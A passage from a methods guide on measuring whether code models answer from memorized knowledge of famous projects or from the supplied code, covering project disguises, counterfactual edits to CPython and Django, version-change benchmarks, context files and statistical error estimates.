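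*AgentXploit* (2026), which describes a system that finds and exploits security flaws in AI agents, reports that disguising code fairly thoroughly had only a small effect. For 20 tasks, the researchers renamed functions, classes and variables, deleted the comments and moved the relevant file. The system succeeded in 43 of 60 runs before the changes and 41 of 60 after. *AgentXploit* takes this as a sign that the system depends little on names and file locations. But with so few runs, the true drop could be 10 percentage points, about as large as in SchrodingerRepo.

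*AgentXploit* also reports the combined results for each pair of runs, which is good practice. The system succeeded in both versions 39 times, only in the original four times, only in the disguised version twice, and in neither 15 times. Many studies report only how often a system fails on the changed version after succeeding on the original. *DynaFix* (2025), for example, compares two repair systems on 467 pairs of original and rewritten bugs from Defects4J. After the rewrite, one system failed on 37% of the bugs it had fixed in the original code, and the other failed on 54%.

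As with De Koning and colleagues' results, counting only the bugs that a system had already fixed exaggerates the drop, because the system would have failed to fix some of them on a second run even without the disguise. A loss rate also leaves out the bugs that a system fixes only in the disguised version. Reporting both losses and gains avoids this mistake, as does running the original version twice to see how much the results vary between runs.

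### Making a disguise

A tester who wants to disguise a project has to decide which names to change. The table gives a starting point.

| Rename or remove | Leave |
|---|---|
| The project's name, folders and files | Language keywords and built-in functions |
| Its classes, functions, parameters and settings | Outside libraries and their functions |
| The same names in issues, tests, comments, documentation and error messages | Names that other software expects, such as HTTP headers |
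| Authors' names, web links, ticket numbers and copyright notices | Constants and text that affect what the program does |

Outside libraries can reveal which project it is. A Python web framework that imports `asgiref` and `sqlparse` is probably Django. Renaming the libraries too would hide this, but it would also keep the model from using general programming knowledge that there is no reason to exclude. If a library is that revealing, it may be better to choose tasks in parts of the project that don't use it.

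Search-and-replace is risky because the same word can have different meanings. If every `set` becomes `suite`, `QuerySet` sensibly becomes `QuerySuite`, but `set_cookie`, where "set" is a verb, becomes `suite_cookie`. *RustMizan* (2026), a set of security tests for the programming language Rust, renames code with a language server, the program that code editors use to find every reference to a name. A language server can still miss names that a program builds while running, such as Django's `get_FOO_display`, which is built from the text `get_%s_display`. A tester has to find and change such names by hand.

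New names should tell a newcomer about as much as the old ones did. In the *CLARC* (2026) code-search experiments, models did much worse when neutral placeholders replaced the original names, and worse still with random names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's score for summarizing classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming. The model recognized one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but described the code line by line without them. A human reader might well have done the same, so a drop like this is not evidence of memory.

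`LedgerSuite` is a poor substitute for `QuerySet`, because a ledger is a record of accounts, while the class represents database queries. Some of the damage from SchrodingerRepo's renaming may come from names like this. `RecordSelection` would be closer in meaning without sounding like Django. To check the new names, the tester can show programmers who don't know the project a short description of each class and ask them to match it to a name. The programmers should match the new names about as accurately as the old ones.

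Rewording the issue requires similar care. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes an automatic rewrite that added "In the United States" to a general-knowledge question, which made the original answer wrong. A rewrite can change an issue in the same way by adding or dropping a condition. The reworded issue also has to use the project's new names.

The disguised version then has to pass a set of tests, even if the changes look harmless. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined 39 published methods meant to rewrite code without changing its behaviour and found that 23 did change it. Besides checking the two conditions that Chen and colleagues use, the tester should apply the gold patch, translated into the new names, and confirm that every test passes. Otherwise a mistake in the disguise could make a task impossible, and every model's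 failure would look like the effect of losing its prior knowledge of the project.

Reference answers to questions about how the code works also need the new names and line numbers. The easiest way to handle this is to keep a table of old and new names and translate the model's answers back before grading, so that the grader can't tell which version an answer came from.

A disguise should also stay private, because a published one can end up in training data. SchrodingerRepo generates new names from a random seed, so a tester can make a different disguise for each run. The tester should also use the same method to disguise some projects that the model can't know, and run enough tasks on them to measure how much difficulty the disguise adds.

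### Checking that the disguise works

The first check is to give the model the reworded issue and some disguised files in a new conversation and ask it to name the project. With ten possible projects and 50 excerpts, a model guessing at random would get about five right on average, and would get ten or more right only about 2.5% of the time. The excerpts should include the files the model will need in the test, since it may recognize a project from one distinctive algorithm. The tester should also ask about the original files. If the model can't name the project from those either, its failure to name it from the disguised files doesn't show that the disguise worked.

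If the model does name the project, the tester can find out which details revealed it and change those too. Mullins, of the University of California San Diego, presented a similar method for financial news, in which one language model keeps hiding and rewording details until another can no longer identify the company. After this rewriting, models identified companies no better than chance in a sample of over 500,000 articles.

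Renaming a project often leaves some old names behind. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), three research assistants removed identifying details by hand from the data and code of published studies. The researchers then gave Claude Code the original papers and had it look for details the assistants had missed. It found authors' names in file paths, identifying filenames and links to personal repositories. For a software project, the tester can give an agent the list of old names and have it search the whole environment, including caches and compiled files.

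The second check is to repeat the no-code condition with the disguised questions. If the disguise works, the model should do no better than when it guesses at similar questions about a project it has never seen. The change in results can be large. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models from seven families to update a program to a new version of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, without access to any files. With the real names, most attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed Pydantic's functions and classes, 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24. Those 24 mostly concern ordinary application setup, which a model can write without knowing the library. The other 29 of the 53 depended on remembering Pydantic's real interface.

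In this check, a grader who expects only the new names can miss that the model has recognized the project. For example, if the model is asked where `LedgerSuite` is defined and answers with the original path, `django/db/models/query.py`, the grader will mark the answer wrong. The tester should therefore grade each answer against both the old and new names. Questions whose answers contain no names, such as what happens when a user submits an empty form, are also useful because the correct answer is the same in both versions.

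The same signs can appear during the main test. Mohammadi and colleagues record whether a model uses the new name, goes back to the original, mixes the two or invents another. A search for `QuerySet` in a project where that name no longer appears is strong evidence that the model recognized Django. Common names are weaker evidence, because a model can guess them. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) had three models restore the original names in recent Java projects after a tool had replaced them with meaningless ones. In the best setup, a model restored 16% of the names exactly, including easy ones such as `getFile`.

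A project that fails these checks needs a stronger disguise, but each change risks removing something a newcomer would need. After every round of changes, the tester should disguise the unknown projects in the same way and test them again. If scores on those projects start to fall too, the disguise is making the tasks harder, and using fewer of the famous project's tasks may be better than disguising them further.

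## Changing what the code does so that the remembered answer is wrong

A disguised project still behaves like the original, so a model that recognizes it can answer correctly from memory. A counterfactual edit prevents this by changing what the code does. For example, the tester raises a limit from 256 to 640 and then asks what the limit is. A model that answers 640 probably read the code, and one that answers 256 probably relied on memory. This is the most direct way to separate reading from memory, because with most other designs the tester has to infer memory from a difference between average scores.

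### An example from CPython

CPython, the standard implementation of Python, creates objects for small integers in advance and reuses them whenever a program needs one of those numbers. This cache is a good thing to edit because its upper limit is a well-known internal detail that depends on a single constant.

The tester first has to check the limit in each release, since a model may remember more than one. In a message on Python's bug tracker, malin (2019) notes that the constant had been 257 since the cache was introduced in January 2007. According to a source comment quoted by Stepp (2021) in *Why does CPython cache small integers "asymmetrically"?*, the range excludes the constant, so the largest cached integer was 256. The limit has since gone up. CPython's *fix _CALL_LEN JIT tests for tuples* mentions a change from 257 to 1025, and a user in the forum thread *There is a better way*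 found that the first beta of Python 3.15 reuses its object for 1024. A current model may remember both limits, so the new one should be neither 256 nor 1024. For a limit of 640, the tester sets the constant to 641.

A tester should also change everything else that mentions or depends on the limit, including comments, documentation, tests and release notes, then rebuild CPython and run its tests. When CPython's developers raised the constant to 1025, they broke some tests that relied on the old value. The documentation still gave the limit as 256 until October 17, 2025, when *Update documentation of preallocated integer range in long.rst* (Dądela, 2025) corrected it. As with a disguised project, the version history must not reveal the edit.

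Running the edited version confirms the new limit, but comparing numbers written directly in the code can give a misleading result. In the discussion *Two aces up Python's sleeve*, a user set two variables to 257 on one line in an early version of Python 3.14 and found that they were the same object, although 257 was outside the cache. The user suspected that the compiler had stored the repeated number only once. Creating the numbers while the program runs is safer. In the edited version, `int("640") is int("640")` should be true and `int("641") is int("641")` should be false.

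The question could then be, "In the supplied source code, what is the largest integer that CPython creates in advance?" If the model is an agent that can run commands, the environment should not contain an unmodified copy of Python, because the agent could use it to test the limit and get the original answer without remembering it.

*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) automates much of this work. A language model changes constants, inputs and parameters in code from public repositories and makes the program print its results. These results become the new reference answers, which is safer than letting a model work them out. But the same step also renames variables and removes comments, so a lower score could come from any of these changes.

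### Scoring the answers

Each answer matches the edited code, the original code or neither:

| Answer | Matches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | Edited code | The model read the limit |
| 256 or 1024 | Original code | The model remembered the limit from a real release |
| 641 | Neither | The model read the constant but missed that the range stops just below it |
| 257 or 1025 | Neither | The model remembered the constant and made the same mistake |
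| 512 | Neither | The model guessed |

The share of answers that match the original code measures how much the model relies on memory. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about different edits, and 82 answers match the edited code, 11 match the original and 7 match neither. The share is then 11%, but the model can rely on memory only for questions whose original answers it knows. If the no-code condition shows that it knew 40 of the original answers, including all 11 that it gave, it relied on memory in 28% of the cases where it could.

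Some original answers may be guesses, since 256 is a natural limit for a programmer to choose. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can ask similar questions about a project the model doesn't know and count how often it gives the conventional value instead of the one in the code.

The tester should also ask the same questions about the unedited code. If the model gets many of these wrong, the questions may be unclear or the relevant passage hard to find, and mistakes on the edited version mean little. A good score is less informative, because the model may have answered from memory. The tester can better check whether the model can read the passage by asking it, in a separate conversation, to copy the line that sets the constant. If the model copies 641 correctly but gives 256 as the limit, its wrong answer probably comes from memory.

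A low rate of original answers doesn't rule out prior knowledge. The model may have memorized the old limit but answered from the edited code. It may also have used its memory of CPython to find the right file, which the edit doesn't prevent.

### Behaviour that changed between releases

Sometimes a project's own developers have already made a suitable change. A tester could give a model the source code of an older CPython release and then of Python 3.15, and ask for the cache limit each time. Both versions are real, so nothing in them looks like a mistake. However, the model may have learned both limits and may use the version number to choose between them. Changes made after the model's training cutoff are therefore best, because the model can remember only the old behaviour.

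The question must also have a different answer in each version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) applies this rule to VersionExec, a set of programming tasks that depend on library versions. The paper runs each generated solution with the old and new versions of the library and drops the task if the solution works with both.

Most benchmarks of version-specific code instead test whether a model remembers how each version of a library works. VersiCode, an early one, covers 300 libraries. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard benchmarks. The first version of GitChameleon had 116 problems, and GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them within ten attempts.

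*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 328 problems from 26 Python libraries and checked the solutions by running them. One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o-mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with two others. The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. When models received the error from a sample test and could try again, the best score was 70%.

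Newer models do much better on a similar test. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on about 124,000 items from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.4 on those that had changed, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 and 86.1. When models had to recall a function's full list of parameters, typically 6% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to a different version. These errors are similar to giving the original answer after a counterfactual edit, except that the models had no code to read.

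Cipollone and colleagues call current models "version-oblivious", partly because telling the models the version did not help them choose the right function. That may be too harsh, because functions that never changed outnumber the others in this task by about five to one, and the version makes no difference for the unchanged ones. The errors in the parameters are stronger evidence that models mix up versions. A tester who edits a constant should therefore look up its value in every release and count each of those values as an original answer.

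### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

The best-known experiment of this kind changes a programming language rather than a project's code. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They asked GPT-4 to work out step by step what 113 programs would return. It was right 73.5% of the time for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy.

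To check that the models could follow the new rule at all, the team also gave them very simple programs, such as one that looks up a single item in a list. GPT-4 got 99.7% of these right in Python and 90.9% in ThonPy, so it could mostly follow the rule. GPT-3.5 fell from 94.1% to 25.9%, so its low score on the full programs may only show that it couldn't follow the rule.

Even GPT-4's drop isn't all due to reliance on memory. A model that gets one lookup right 91% of the time will get four in a row right only about 68% of the time. Lack of practice also lowers accuracy. In another of the team's 11 tasks, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 with 38.6% accuracy, which rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Counting the wrong ThonPy answers that were correct for Python would have shown more directly how often GPT-4 fell back on Python's rule.

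A later experiment tested unfamiliar rules separately from rules that contradict what a model has learned. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the rules of a small language and asked for the final values of the variables in a program. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B got 89% of the variables right under the usual rules, 78% when new symbols replaced the familiar operators, and 39% when the familiar operators had swapped meanings. The model could apply unfamiliar rules fairly well, so most of the drop to 39% probably comes from the conflict with the old meanings. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses the same kind of swap, in which `+` means subtraction and `<` means "greater than".

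*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) used a version of three-way scoring on small Llama 3 models. Each model solved a programming problem, then received it again with a notice that one of the functions it had used was deprecated (officially outdated) and had been replaced by an identical one with `new_` before its name. The table shows which function the models used the second time.

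| Model | Old function only | New function only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 83.3% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 75.8% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 25.7% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. Their code results show the opposite, since the largest model followed the notice most often. The conclusion fits their questions about capital cities better. When the prompt named a false capital, the 8B model still gave the real one 99% of the time, compared with 35% for the 1B model. But rejecting a false statement about the world is sensible, whereas in a question about supplied code, the code is correct by definition.

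A model is also less likely to accept a false version of a fact it knows well. The 8B model accepted false Olympic champions in 77% of cases but almost never accepted a false capital. A tester who edits only famous constants will therefore probably find more reliance on memory than one who edits obscure details of the same project.

In practice, this conflict arises when a library changes after a model is trained. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes and asked 11 older models to write code that used them. Given only a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it in 75% of cases, and 43% of those attempts ran. With the full documentation, these figures rose to 93% and 66%. Having the models reason step by step and check their own code raised the share of attempts that ran by another 11 percentage points.

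The researchers' breakdown of the errors suggests that outdated habits caused few of the failures, although they emphasize how persistent such habits are. With the documentation and the extra reasoning, the models ignored the change in 195 of 2,970 answers. They used only the old function in 16.4% of those 195, or about 1% of all answers. Another 42.1% of the 195 left out the change altogether, which can also mean that the model wrote what it remembered. Together, these two groups make up about 4% of all answers. Nearly half of the code that tried to follow the change but failed to run had errors unrelated to the change.

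### When few answers match the original

Memory can affect the results even if a model almost never gives the original answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. They tested nine models on questions that required calculation or other reasoning. Where the replacement changed the correct answer, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented text. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the original article.

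One explanation is that memory helps a model avoid mistakes on a familiar text. If it misreads a date in an article about the Apollo programme, its memory of the facts may help it correct the error. With invented facts it loses this check, and its mistakes can produce any wrong answer, not just the remembered one. Invented texts may also be harder to follow in general, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because only three of the nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers stayed the same.

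The rate of original answers would probably be higher in an edited copy of CPython, because the familiar names remain and can trigger recall. Still, a tester should report both this rate and how much accuracy falls between the unedited and edited versions. The rate also depends on the denominator. Tighidet and colleagues divide by the number of wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 90% of the questions about the invented texts correctly, so its rate of 2.0% means it gave the original answer to well under 1% of the questions.

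### How an edit can go wrong

**The edit looks like a bug.** Suppose a tester changes `\Z` back to `$` in Django's username pattern, which lets names end with a line break again. A model may assume this is a mistake and describe what the code should do. An agent may even repair it. A limit of 640 is less likely to cause this problem because it isn't obviously wrong.

The new behaviour should also fit the function's name. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes an agent that had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. One called `has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty()`, and the agent wrongly assumed it knew what both functions did. It kept reasoning incorrectly even after receiving their definitions. If a tester edits a function so that it contradicts its name, a wrong answer may come from the name rather than from memory of the project.

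**The old value remains somewhere.** If the documentation still gives the limit as 256, a model that answers 256 may have read it there. The tester should search for the constant's name, the old limit in numbers and words, and any figures based on it, such as the cache's total size. Searching CPython for "256" alone would return many unrelated lines.

Leftover facts can also make a text harder to understand. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers in an article, accuracy fell until about half of them were new, then partly recovered. A half-edited project may confuse a model in the same way, and the tester could mistake that confusion for reliance on memory.

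A model may answer correctly for the edited code but also mention the original value, as in "The limit is 640, although CPython normally uses 256." The remark is direct evidence of prior knowledge. A program that searches for "256" would wrongly count this reply as the remembered answer, so the tester should ask for the final answer on a separate line and can then record such remarks separately.

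A model that notices one strange value may read the rest of the code more carefully, which lowers the rate of original answers. To limit this, the tester can put each edit in a separate copy of the project and mix questions about the edits with questions about unedited code. Telling the model that the code has been modified makes the edit seem less like a mistake, but it also warns the model not to trust its memory. To learn how models behave without that warning, the tester should leave it out of at least some runs.

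### Questions that take several steps

A correct answer after an edit shows that the model used the supplied code, but the model may have only found the constant's name and copied the `641` next to it, which requires no knowledge of Python. To test whether the model understands how the cache works, the question has to make it use the limit.

For example, suppose a program creates every whole number from 200 to 700 twice at run time and keeps all the results. The model is asked for how many of these numbers the two copies are the same object. The answer is 441 with the edited limit of 640, 57 with the older limit of 256, and 501 with the newer limit of 1024. The model has to know what the cache does, find its limit and count correctly, and the answer still shows which limit it used.

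With two edits, a wrong answer can also show which step relied on memory. Besides the constant for the upper limit, CPython has one for negative numbers, which malin gives as 5. The original cache therefore holds 257 + 5 = 262 integers. At 32 bytes each on a 64-bit computer, that comes to 8,384 bytes. Suppose the tester changes the two constants to 641 and 12, states the size of each object in the question and asks how much memory the cache takes up:

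| Answer | Calculation | Source of the constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20,896 bytes | (641 + 12) × 32 | Both from the edited code |
| 20,672 bytes | (641 + 5) × 32 | Only the upper limit from the edited code |
| 8,608 bytes | (257 + 12) × 32 | Only the negative limit from the edited code |
| 8,384 bytes | (257 + 5) × 32 | Both from memory |

Stating the object size helps because models can fail at such questions in two ways. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models a fact that contradicted their training and asked questions that required combining it with something they already knew. In some answers, the models ignored the new fact. In others, they relied on it too heavily and failed to use the knowledge that was still correct. If the tester leaves out the object size, a wrong answer could come from either problem.

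Longer questions also produce more ordinary mistakes, so more answers will match neither version. The tester should ask the same multi-step questions about the unedited code and compare the error rates.

Changing a rule instead of a number is a stronger test of whether a model understands a mechanism. Django tries a site's login back ends in order and normally stops at the first one that accepts the user. A tester could change this so that Django tries all of them and uses the last one that accepts. The question would describe a site with three back ends, where only the second and third accept a given username and password, and each returns a different account. It would then ask which account the user is logged in to. The edit changes the correct answer from the second back end's account to the third's. No single line contains the answer, so the model has to follow the loop or guess. To make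 lucky guesses less of a problem, the tester needs several such questions with different arrangements of back ends.

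## Designing, analysing and reporting the whole test

A tester who only compares a famous project with an unknown one, or only disguises the famous one, can mistake difficulty for memory. Combining the two methods helps, but not every test needs both. The right controls depend on the claim:

| Claim | Main result | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands code it has never seen | Score on several unknown projects, with the code | Checks that the projects are unknown, and no-code scores to measure guessing |
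| The model can help with this particular project | Score on new questions about the project, with the code | A search for earlier public answers, and a sealed environment |
| Documentation, retrieval or a search tool helps the model | Difference between scores with and without the aid | The same comparison on known and unknown projects |

Disguising a project would be a mistake when testing how well a model helps with that project, because the disguise can keep the model from using knowledge that makes it useful there.

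Rankings of models need less correction if all the models have memorized about the same amount. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 older open models on original and paraphrased questions from four general benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But paraphrasing only interferes with memory of the wording. A model that knows Django well keeps its advantage on a reworded question about Django, so this result is weak evidence of how models would rank on private code.

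### Why famous projects understate the benefit of documentation and tools

An aid can add only answers that the model would otherwise miss, which is why the search tool in the earlier example added 80 points on an unknown project but only 24 on a famous one. In general, if the model answers a share *k* of the questions without the aid, and the aid supplies a share *a* of the missing answers:

gain = *a* × (1 − *k*)

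A model given documentation instead of the code starts from its no-code score, which is higher on a famous project. The tester can also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which gives 80% for both projects in the example. This comparison is fairer but imperfect, because the questions a model can't answer from memory may also be harder to answer with the documentation.

A model's access to the code can hide the benefit of an aid, just as its memory of the code can. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026), one model described source files and another used the descriptions to fix bugs. A description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71% when the second model couldn't see the source file, but added nothing when it could.

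Documentation helped when it contained something the code did not show. One small program written for the study applied access rules in the order it received them. According to its description, higher-priority rules should come first and a ban should override a permission of equal priority. A weak model asked to add a function that followed this policy failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it.

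### Context files on well-known and lesser-known projects

Many projects now include a context file for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, that describes how the project is organized and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on popular projects from SWE-bench and on lesser-known ones. The table gives the average success rates of four models.

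| Tasks | No context file | File written by a model | File written by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 11 popular projects | 48.8% | 48.3% | none available |
| 138 tasks, 12 lesser-known projects | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the model-written ones made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file, and the model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The paper reports this advantage as 7%, a relative figure that corresponds to about 4 percentage points.

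Scores were slightly lower with the model-written files than without them, on both popular and lesser-known projects. If prior knowledge had hidden a benefit of the files on the popular projects, the files should have helped more on the lesser-known ones. These results don't rule out a hidden benefit of a few points, because each model's score on the lesser-known projects has a standard error of about 4 points.

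The two sets of tasks also differ in their descriptions. A model wrote the descriptions for the lesser-known projects, which made those tasks easier. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. The easier descriptions probably explain why the models did better on the projects they knew less about.

A better explanation for the lack of benefit is that the files repeat what the documentation already says. After the team deleted the other documentation and example code from the lesser-known projects, model-written files raised success rates by an average of 2.7 points. To check for contamination, the team also compared tasks from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no consistent difference. But for most models, only 17 to 23 tasks were from before the cutoff, too few to show much.

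In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no effect on success either, using 17 tasks from three projects. Khatri's review of the near misses suggests that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent retried requests after it had expired.

One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the file in its prompt, compared with 3.7 without it. Khatri treats this result as exploratory, but it is a good reason to record time and actions as well as success.

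Neither study shows that prior knowledge hides a benefit of context files. A tester who finds no benefit should also show that the test could have detected one, for example by including a few tasks that require a fact found only in the aid. Arman and Molybog ran such a check.

### The full design

The full design uses a known and an unknown project, each in original and disguised form, and the model answers every question with and without the code. A low score without the code is a better reason to treat a project as unknown than low popularity is. Alebachew and colleagues found only weak correlations, below 0.22, between a project's stars or forks and the models' scores, though even their least popular project had 958 stars.

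In the following invented example, a tester asks 100 questions about each project. The questions are matched for difficulty, and the environment is sealed.

| Project | Form | Score without code | Score with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Original | 47% | 80% |
| Known | Disguised | 21% | 66% |
| Unknown | Original | 19% | 62% |
| Unknown | Disguised | 18% | 58% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

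| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown, original, without code | 47% and 19% | How much more does the model know, or guess, about the known project? |
| Known, original and disguised, without code | 47% and 21% | Does the disguise stop the model from using what it knows? |
| Unknown, original, without and with code | 19% and 62% | How much does unfamiliar code help the model? |
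| Known, original, without and with code | 47% and 80% | How much does the code add to what the model already knows? |
| Known and unknown, original, with code | 80% and 62% | How large is the combined effect of familiarity and difficulty? |
| Loss from the disguise on each project, with code | 14 and 4 points | How much does familiarity contribute to the score on the known project? |

The code adds 33 points on the known project and 43 on the unknown one, so a test on the known project alone would understate how much the code helps. The tester can also add a version of the code with counterfactual edits to see how often the model still gives the remembered answer.

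### Estimating the effect of familiarity

The disguise costs the model 14 points on the known project and 4 on the unknown one. The model had no memories of the unknown project to lose, so those 4 points are an estimate of the difficulty that the disguise adds. Subtracting them leaves the effect of familiarity:

(80 − 66) − (62 − 58) = 10 points

This calculation is a difference-in-differences. Xiao and Cheng used the same idea to detect memorized questions, but their control was a model that had not seen the questions rather than a project that no model had seen. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a text, even the models they treated as clean scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version, a drop that would have looked like memorization without a control. After subtracting the clean models' drop, they found an average effect of 18.7 points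 across four benchmarks for models deliberately trained on the test questions, and about −1 point for models trained only on the benchmarks' ordinary training data.

The 10-point estimate assumes that the disguise makes both projects harder by the same amount. This may be false if, for example, one project has better comments that make up for the lost names. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" is measured in points, as a proportion of correct answers, or in odds. The 4 points lost on the unknown project are 6.5% of the model's correct answers there. Losing the same proportion of 80% on the known project would be a drop of 5.2 points, which would lower the estimate to 8.8. If the disguise instead reduces the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both projects, the estimate is 11.2. The choice of measure matters more when the two projects' original scores are further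 apart.

The estimate also leaves out any familiarity that remains after the disguise. The model still scores 8 points higher on the known project when both are disguised, because that project's questions are easier, because the model still recognizes some of the code, or both.

### Calculating the error

The margin of error depends on how many individual answers changed, which the four scores don't show. Suppose that after the disguise, the model loses 20 correct answers on the known project and gains 6. On the unknown project, it loses 10 and gains 6. With *n* questions, *L* answers lost and *G* gained, the standard error of the loss is:

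SE = √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*) / *n*

This is essentially the formula for paired differences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models, simplified for answers that are either right or wrong. The calculation for the example is:

- Known project: √(20 + 6 − 14²/100) / 100 = 4.9 points
- Unknown project: √(10 + 6 − 4²/100) / 100 = 4.0 points
- Difference between the two losses: √(4.9² + 4.0²) = 6.3 points

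The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 6.3, or about −2 to 22 points, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish no effect of familiarity from one of more than 20 points. With 400 questions per project and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 16. Treating the four scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 9.3 points instead of 6.3, losing much of the precision the data allow.

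Even the wide interval may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

The tester can plan the number of questions using a rule that Xiao and Cheng apply. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be at least 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a 10-point effect requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, which takes roughly 310 questions per project in this example. With 100 questions, the chance of detecting that effect is only about 35%. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,250 questions per project. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can do similar calculations for simpler designs.

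A small pilot helps the tester estimate how many answers will change. The tester should run one for each model, because questions that a model always or never gets right add little, and these questions can differ between models. In Khatri's study, 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted gave mixed results for one agent but not the other.

### Repeated runs

Repeated runs make the results more precise, but the tester should first average the runs for each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages, so that five runs of 100 questions count as a sample of 100 rather than 500.

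The benefit of running each question several times depends on how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

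Repeated runs often help more when both conditions use the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in such comparisons the variation between runs is typically larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models question by question and averaging several runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

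In Khatri's simulation with 17 tasks, going from 3 runs to 10 raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. These results suggest that adding runs is useful, although Khatri writes that it "barely helps". Khatri also estimates that detecting a 10-point effect takes 120 to 200 tasks, so more runs can't replace more tasks.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 13 runs of each of 36 tasks. For some models and outcomes, the 13 runs gave about as much information as five independent runs, and for others barely more than one. A pilot with a few runs per question shows how much extra runs would add in the tester's own case.

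Using a different disguise for each run also averages out the effect of an unlucky choice of names.

### Several questions about the same project

Questions about the same project are not independent either, since some projects are harder than others. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, questions about projects driven by configuration files, such as yt-dlp, were consistently hard, while models did better on seaborn. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much this increases the variance:

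design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (questions per project − 1)

Here *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a project, from 0 (no more similar than across projects) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is only 0.02, the design effect for 100 questions about one project is 2.98, so the true standard error is 1.7 times the simple formula's value. For ten questions about each of ten projects, the design effect is 1.18 and the true standard error is only 9% larger than that value.

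The invented example has one known and one unknown project, so it provides no information about how results vary between projects. Its interval of 4 to 16 points applies only to new questions about the same two projects, and asking more questions would not extend it to another pair.

The tester could make better use of 400 questions of each kind by asking 40 about each of ten known and ten unknown projects. The tester calculates one loss for each project and treats the 20 losses as the data. Suppose the average losses are again 14 and 4 points, with standard deviations of 9 points among the known projects and 8 among the unknown ones. The standard error of the 10-point difference is √(9²/10 + 8²/10) = 3.8 points. With so few projects, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.1 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 2 to 18 points. It is wider than before, but it applies to other projects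 like these.

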